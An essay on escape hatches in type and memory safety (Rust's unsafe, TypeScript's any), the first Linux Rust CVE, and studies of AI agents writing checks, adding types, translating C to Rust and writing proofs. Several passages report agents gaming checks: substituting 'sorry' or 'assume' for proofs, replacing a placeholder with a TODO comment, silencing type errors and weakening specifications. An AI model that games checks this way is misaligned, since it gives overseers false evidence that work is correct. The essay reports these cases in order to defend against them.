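In May 2024, about 127,000 published Rust packages contained a significant amount of code. According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, 19% of them used `unsafe`, mostly to call code in other languages, and 34% directly called another package that used it. Earlier counts of packages using `unsafe` were slightly higher, at 21% in January 2023 in *Fearless Unsafe* (2024) and about 25% in a study summarised by Reid in *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* The share of packages understates how many programs depend on unsafe code, because the most downloaded packages contained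 more of it than others, according to *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020).

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, examined 186 memory-safety bugs in Rust, including every one in the CVE catalogue up to the end of 2020. All but one required `unsafe` code, and the exception was a compiler bug. This is expected from Rust's design, so the study is most useful as a test of safe Rust, which passed. Many of the bugs were also milder than a typical C vulnerability, because a library offered a function that safe code could misuse, but the library did no damage by itself.

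In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had AI agents audit 19 widely used Rust packages, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries or the operating system's functions. The agents found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, meaning that the language's rules no longer limit what the program may do. Code without `unsafe` could trigger 191 of them. For example, a program can use ssh2, a package for connecting to other computers, to look up which login methods a server accepts. If it does this twice and then prints the first result, it reads freed memory, even if its own code bans `unsafe`.

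These packages are not a fair sample of Rust, because wrapping C code requires a lot of `unsafe`. Most of the bugs also occur only when a caller does something unusual. Rust's package manager, cargo, uses two of the audited wrappers. Together they had 44 of the bugs, but the audit found that cargo could trigger only two of those bugs.

### What RustBelt proved about libraries

Progress and preservation don't cover libraries that use `unsafe`, so Jung and colleagues took another approach. They defined what each type promises about a value's behaviour and asked whether each piece of code keeps those promises. Their proof has three parts:

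1. Code that follows the typing rules keeps the promises.
2. A program in which every part keeps its promises never has undefined behaviour.
3. For each library that uses `unsafe`, the method produces a condition that somebody has to prove.

The first two parts need proving only once, and a computer checked those proofs. Jung and colleagues also proved the condition for several important libraries, including `Mutex`, Rust's standard lock, which is safe only if no more than one thread can reach its contents at a time.

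If every library in a program meets its conditions and the rest of the code is safe, the whole program will be safe. Testing each library separately doesn't establish this, because programmers have found bugs that arose only when several apparently safe libraries interacted.

Jung and colleagues proved this for a simplified language that leaves out some of Rust's features and some of the complications of how threads share memory. They also had to rewrite the libraries in that language, so they could have missed a mistake in the original Rust code. Even so, their work uncovered a previously unknown bug in Rust. Most packages have no such proof, so their developers have to rely on tests and review.

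### The first CVE for Rust code in Linux

On 16 December 2025, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, published the first CVE for its Rust code. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, which Android programs use to send each other messages. Binder keeps a list of items for each node, the object that receives messages, and removes items from it like this:

```rust
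unsafe { node_inner.death_list.remove(self) };
```

The list is doubly linked, so removing an item changes the links in its neighbours. A comment above the block explained that this was safe because an item was always either in its own node's list or in no list, so no other thread could be changing its links.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes how another function broke that assumption. The function locked the list, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and then worked through the temporary list. If a second thread removed one of the items in the meantime, both threads could change the same links at once. This corrupted memory and crashed the kernel. The developers fixed the bug by making the function take items directly from the original list.

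A reviewer who read only the `unsafe` block and its comment would have had little reason to object. The assumption covered every list an item might be in, so checking it required reading all the code that moved items.

Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), wrote that the bug could only cause a crash and didn't let anyone exploit the corrupted memory. OSV lists its severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *Bug 2422751 (CVE-2025-68260)* (2025) rates it medium. Kroah-Hartman also pointed out that the other 159 kernel CVEs issued that day were for C code. This ratio is weak evidence of how safe the two languages are, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

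Momeu and Sen later found 11 cases of undefined behaviour in the interfaces the kernel's Rust drivers rely on, but did not show that an ordinary program could trigger any of them.

### Do agents use `any` more than people?

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people.

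The ratio is ninefold, but Lee and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of only 0.32, which researchers usually consider small to medium. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 1.92 ÷ 0.32 = 6. When the average is only 2.16, a spread that large suggests that a few requests added `any` many times and most added little or none.

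The agents and people may also have been doing different work. Lee and colleagues counted uses per request rather than per line. The agents also used more kinds of advanced type features (5.5 to 6.7 per request, compared with 2.7 for people), so their requests may have contained more typed code.

The agents also differed. Cursor added `any` 2.46 times for each time it removed one, and OpenAI Codex 2.34 times, while GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. Lee and colleagues downloaded the data in October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones behind these agents. No one seems to have repeated the study with newer agents, so a team would need to count how often its current agent adds and removes `any`.

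Lee and colleagues found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests but only 25.3% of people's, and they warn that reviewers may be letting type problems through. However, they also report that projects rejected 42.6% of agents' requests and 2.6% of people's. If these figures cover the same requests, most of the people's requests were still undecided. Of the decided requests, projects accepted about 91% of people's and 52% of agents'.

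### Keeping exceptions countable

A team can ban an escape hatch by default and allow it only in a few places. In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` block in a package. The developers of Tock, an operating system for small devices such as security keys, ban `unsafe` in some of its packages. *Tock* (2026) reports that the kernel grew significantly over a decade while the amount of unsafe code stayed steady. The ban probably helped, but the developers say keeping the amount low took continuous work.

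Tock's developers kept finding new uses for `unsafe` in the packages that allowed it and building other code on those uses, and some of them are now hard to remove. The developers wish they had provided more ready-made safe interfaces, similar to the reviewed builders for database queries. They banned nearly all outside packages because a package's unsafe code could break the kernel's guarantees. They later made an exception for certain cryptography libraries, since writing their own would have been risky too.

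Teams can also require a written reason for each exception. Rust's linter can reject an `unsafe` block that has no safety comment, but it can't verify that the comment is true, and the one in Binder was false. Still, the comment gives reviewers a specific claim to check.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) applies this idea to agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment with an explanation, and it marks real bugs for a person to review. If a later change removes the error, TypeScript reports that the comment is unnecessary, so outdated exceptions don't go unnoticed. No experiment seems to have tested whether written reasons reduce mistakes.

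The checker's settings need protection as well, because one line in a settings file can exempt a whole folder from checking. GitHub lets a team require that particular people approve changes to particular files, so the programmer or agent who wants an exception can't grant it alone. This is a sensible precaution, especially with agents that try to make a failing check pass, but no one seems to have measured its effect.

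Finally, a CI check can count the exceptions and block any change that raises the total. Without that limit, the total can keep growing, as it did in Shopify's to-do lists.

What a check counts also matters. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) gives agents a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each file, so they can work towards zero. An agent could lower that number by merging ten small blocks into one large one, which would put more code inside `unsafe`. Counting the lines inside the blocks would prevent this.

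### Does one exception ruin the guarantee?

Momeu and Sen write that a single unsound function voids Rust's guarantees for every program that uses it. The compiler's approval of a program that uses emap or ssh2 therefore doesn't prove that the program is free of memory errors. Since most Rust programs depend on some unsafe code, a critic who calls the enforcement an illusion is right that the guarantee doesn't always hold.

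But the program can still be much safer, because reviewers know where to look. In Android, about 200,000 of the 5 million lines of Rust are inside `unsafe` blocks. The Binder bug shows that reviewers also have to read the code that each block's assumptions depend on. If that makes the total five times as large, they have to examine 1 million lines closely, whereas if the same code were C++, a memory error could be anywhere in the 5 million. Android's record of a single near-miss, CVE-2025-48530, suggests that the smaller task is manageable.

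Tools can focus on the places where checks are switched off. Yin and colleagues' analyser found 36 of the 53 known bugs in a test set, and about half of its warnings were correct. It also found 114 new bugs in 83 packages. *Fearless Unsafe* classified a set of CVEs and traced 86% of them to misuse of the standard library's unsafe functions, so reviewers could start by searching for calls to those functions.

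The defence works less well for `any`, because the exception spreads:

```typescript
const order: any = JSON.parse(text);
const price = order.price;    // also any
const total = price + 5;      // also any
```

The programmer wrote `any` once, but the checker has stopped checking three variables. If the program passes `total` to a function in a different file, checking can be lost there too. Searching for `any` finds the place where the programmer turned off checking, but not the other code that is unchecked as a result.

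TypeScript has a safer alternative to `any` called `unknown`. A variable of this type can also hold anything, but the compiler won't let the program read `order.price` until the code has checked what `order` contains. A team that bans `any` and allows `unknown` can still accept data from outside, and that data lacks a known type only until the code checks it.

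## Can AI make enforcement cheaper?

Programmers often object to strict enforcement because of the work it takes. This can include writing checks, adding types to old programs, proving that code is correct, and dealing with existing uses of `any` or `unsafe` when a team bans them. AI agents can now do much of this work quickly, but how much they save depends on how easily the team can tell whether the result is right.

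### Turning written rules into checks

Agents often break the rules in a context file, but a machine can enforce many of those rules once somebody has written the checks. Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, had AI models write them. The system, ContextCov, splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" shouldn't apply to the whole project. A model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself, then sorts it into one of four kinds. These examples come from the context file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

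| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | A script intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Code patterns | Prefer `async`/`await` to `then` | A program searches the structure of the code |
| Module structure | Layers run from `base` to `workbench` | A program examines files and imports |
| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | A model judges the change and can only warn |

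An agent writes the first three kinds of check as short Python programs, which developers can read and edit. Only the last kind needs a model when it runs.

Sharma generated 788 checks for 12 open-source Python projects and ran them on the existing code. The checks reported 5,435 violations. People examined 384 of these reports and judged 82.8% of them correct. At that rate, about 930 of all the reports, or 17%, were false alarms. This is far lower than the 97% that Hatton's figures imply for MISRA C, but it would exceed Google's 10% limit for warnings in code review.

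GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug fixes in these projects. When the rules were only in its prompt, 67.0% of its finished changes broke none of them. When the checks also reported violations and GPT-5.2 had up to five rounds to correct them, the share rose to 88.3%. When a second model reviewed the changes instead, the share was 50.3%.

These figures favour ContextCov because Sharma scored all three arrangements with ContextCov's own checks. If a check encodes a rule incorrectly, an agent that passes it still counts as compliant. A model also wrote the context files for the experiment, using rules it found in the projects' documentation and settings. Developers' own files contain many vaguer statements, which are harder to turn into checks.

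The agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the checks, compared with 53.0% with the prompt alone and 52.3% with the reviewing model. It could use as many rounds with the reviewing model as with the checks, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Tasks took an average of 422 seconds with the checks and 328 with the prompt alone.

Checks for security flaws are harder to write. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 tasks based on real vulnerabilities and their fixes. For each, an agent had 50 minutes to write a static analyser check that reported the vulnerable version of the code but not the fixed one, and raised few false alarms elsewhere. Across 21 combinations of model and agent software, 78% of attempts produced a check that compiled and 74% produced one that distinguished the two versions, but only 32% met every requirement. The best combination, Claude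 Opus 4.8 with the OpenCode agent, succeeded 45% of the time.

Some of the failed attempts may still have produced usable checks, because success also required the agent to finish normally and to get a passing grade from a model on how it had worked. Without those two requirements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate with OpenCode would have been 49% instead of 40%.

Agents did worst in C and C++, whose compilers leave the most memory errors for other tools to find. The best model for those languages succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, compared with 65% for the best in Python and 53% to 54% for the best in Java, JavaScript and Go. The language may not be the reason, because He and colleagues used one analyser for C and C++ and another for the rest, and 107 of the 159 C and C++ tasks came from the Linux kernel.

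Code that didn't compile caused only about 1% of the failures that He and colleagues analysed. A quarter of the agents ran out of time, and 21% didn't capture what made the code vulnerable. For example, one plan was to follow each path through the program, but the finished check only searched for a pattern and ignored locks and conditions. A team can catch many such mistakes by running every new check on an example of the error and on its corrected version. This takes little effort if the team wrote the rule because of a real bug.

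### Adding types to old code

*AgenticTyper* uses agents to add types to old JavaScript in the form of comments:

```javascript
/** @param {number} price */
function withDelivery(price) {
  return price + 5;
}
```

TypeScript treats the comment as a type, but the comment doesn't change what the program does. After each edit, a script converts the old and new versions to plain JavaScript and compares them. If they differ, the script alerts the agent that the edit would change what the program does. This comparison works without tests, which is useful because old projects often have few.

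On two company projects totalling 81,000 lines, the agents dealt with all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a task that had taken an experienced developer a full working day. But the agents also inserted 409 comments that silence an error, so they may have silenced more errors than they fixed. About 383 of the comments were needed to preserve the program's behaviour, but the agents could have avoided the other 26 by tracing the errors to their source.

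These results cover only the first of three planned stages. The second will require types throughout the program, and the third will turn on TypeScript's strict checks, including those for missing values. Fixing the errors that strict checks reveal often means rewriting code, which would make the two versions differ even when the change was correct. The team would then need tests or manual checks.

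### Translating C to Rust

Translating old C into Rust by hand is very expensive. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at the US military research agency DARPA to automate the work. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the programme aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer.

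Translating C to Rust improves safety only if most of the result is safe Rust. C2Rust, an older translator that follows fixed rules, copies C's use of pointers directly. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that, on average, 70% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe, and only 5 of 24 programs compiled and passed their tests. ORBIT, a system of AI agents, got 22 of the 24 to pass, with about 0.1% of lines unsafe. The largest program had about 3,600 lines.

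Six teams have worked on TRACTOR since June 2025. *ORBIT* reports that they correctly translated an average of 82.2% of its first set of 150 C programs to Rust, with individual teams ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set and three larger projects that the programme has since released.

Okhravi and colleagues count the operations that need `unsafe` instead of the lines inside `unsafe` blocks, but this count can still mislead. A Rust library that replaces a C library needs some unsafe code so that C programs can still call it, ideally just a thin wrapper around safe functions. One team's translation contained a safe function, but the unsafe wrapper never called it and did all the work itself. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a stricter method, in which the compiler forbids `unsafe`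 in each translated module, though the wrappers may still need it. The AI tries again until the module builds or it runs out of attempts.

The compiler can't check whether the Rust program does what the C program did. TRACTOR's evaluators run both on the same inputs and compare their output, error messages, return codes and any files they change. Okhravi and colleagues do not claim that programs that pass are equivalent on other inputs. Small differences are easy to miss. In one of ORBIT's failures, the C program calculated a power at double precision, while the Rust version used single precision and got slightly different answers.

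Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined 11 AI translators whose developers had released both the C and the Rust, and found defects in translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but one translation printed the last three lines. The true number is probably higher, because the tests caught only 20% to 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the translator.

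The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the defect.

Trying again until a check passes makes a weak check more dangerous. Suppose a wrong translation has a 5% chance of passing the tests, and an agent keeps trying until one passes. If 30% of its attempts are right, the accepted translation is wrong with a probability of

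0.7 × 0.05 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 10%.

If only 3% of its attempts are right, the probability rises to 62%. Passing the same tests is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when the program is harder to translate.

Translated tests may be weaker than the originals too. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, had three current agents translate the tests of 50 C++ projects into Rust:

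| Measure | Original C++ tests | Translated Rust tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of the program that the tests run | 75% | 61–65% |
| Planted bugs caught | 56% | 49–51% |
| Unusual cases tested | 34% | 29–30% |

The comparison is inexact because the Rust programs have different lines from the C++ ones. But some projects lost far more than the average, and tests that agents wrote from scratch for the Rust code nearly always caught at least as many planted bugs. A team should probably have an agent both translate the existing tests and write new ones. The team can also reuse tests that only run the finished program and check its output, since those don't need translating.

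Despite these problems, companies translated some very large programs in 2026. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, moved 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Anthropic owns Bun, whose creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, as Bun (2026) discloses. GitHub's new version of the software behind its Copilot agent has 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

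Neither program was written in C, and both teams were translating their own product, which they could test and fix while it was in use. An old C library that nobody understands is a harder case. Google has replaced one such library, giflib, which reads GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version runs about as fast as the original, but that AI translation still needs human oversight. Differential fuzzing compares the two versions on the same generated inputs, so it can reach cases that no existing test covers.

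Most of the work has shifted from writing the new code to checking that it works. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's switch from Python to Rust for its Messages API, which lets other programs use its models. Teams also need to check more than output, since *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that newer translation methods reduce some unsafe code but often make programs slower or more likely to panic.

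### Proofs that don't depend on their author

A machine-checked proof covers every input, including those that no test tries. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, a programmer can state what a function requires and what it guarantees. Suppose `balance` is the part of a payment that the shop can still refund:

```dafny
method Refund(balance: nat, amount: nat) returns (remaining: nat)
  requires amount <= balance
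  ensures remaining == balance - amount
{
  remaining := balance - amount;
}
```

A `nat` is a whole number that can't be negative. Dafny has to prove that the result is never negative, which follows from the `requires` line, and that the result satisfies the `ensures` line. Like Liquid Haskell, Dafny passes these claims to an automatic solver and checks the `requires` condition wherever the program calls `Refund`. Verus, a tool for Rust, works similarly. In Lean, a small core program checks every step of the supplied proof against fixed rules.

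The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. In the translation example, each wrong program had a 5% chance of passing the tests. With a sound proof checker, a program that violates its specification cannot pass, however many times the agent tries.

An agent's success rate therefore affects the cost of a proof, but not whether the team can trust it. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts would produce a proof 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so some programs would remain unproved.

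Before AI, cost kept such proofs rare. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, describes two famous examples, the seL4 kernel (roughly 10,000 lines of C) and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave like the originals. Enyedi considers such work too expensive for most software. That may change, because AI systems can now write many proofs and a computer can check them cheaply.

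Proof tools have ways to bypass their checks too. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, with a warning, and Dafny's `assume` treats a claim as true without proving it. An agent trying to finish a task may use them. During ORBIT's development, some agents satisfied an instruction to fill in a function by replacing the placeholder with a "TODO" comment. A team has to ban these shortcuts and stop the agent from weakening the specification.

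### Proved, but wrong

Suppose the programmer wants to say that a refund can't increase the balance, and writes a weaker guarantee:

```dafny
method Refund(balance: nat, amount: nat) returns (remaining: nat)
  requires amount <= balance
  ensures remaining <= balance
{
  remaining := balance;
}
```

Dafny accepts this version because every number is less than or equal to itself. But the balance never falls, so a customer could claim the same refund repeatedly. As with the sorting function that always returns an empty list, the proof is valid but the specification is too weak.

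Hassnain found a real case in VERT, one of the 11 translators. The C function calculated n(2n − 1), but the Rust translation calculated n², so for n = 3 the C function returns 15 and the Rust translation returns 9. VERT passed the translation after checking it with Kani, a tool that checks a condition for every input within set limits. But the test setup fixed the input to the Rust function at 12 and allowed the other version only 0 or 1, and Kani never reached the line that compared the results. The same fault affected 20 other wrong translations.

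Repairing the comparison would not have been enough for this function, because the two formulas agree at 0 and 1, and a check limited to those inputs would still have accepted the translation. Hassnain recommends confirming that a verifier reaches the condition it is supposed to check and testing every check on programs with known errors.

### What people still have to decide

The remaining work is mostly choosing rules, stating them correctly and judging exceptions. An agent can make suggestions, but a checker can't compare them with what the team wants until somebody has made that clear.

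Even a faithful translation from C to Rust involves choosing which behaviour to keep. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte space. A longer password can overwrite the variable that records success, so the program accepts a wrong password. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw, which changed its behaviour for the better. In other programs, however, users may depend on strange behaviour. Okhravi and colleagues write that the best way to handle such undefined behaviour is unclear, though they consider a silent change the worst option.

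Stating a rule can be just as difficult. If a context file contains the instruction "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), ContextCov blocks three rival tools throughout the project, though the developers may have meant only one folder. Sharma argues that strict readings are safer for agents working alone, because developers will notice a wrongly blocked command and can correct the rule, but may never notice a violation that a looser check allows. This seems right for minor mistakes such as a blocked command, but a team whose agents are blocked too often may turn the checks off.

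Reviewing exceptions can take up much of the time that AI saves. At one minute each, the 409 comments that AgenticTyper's agents inserted would take a developer almost seven hours to review, nearly as long as the working day that the agents replaced. But the agents mark apparent bugs, so the developer can deal with those first and look at the other exceptions when somebody next changes that code.
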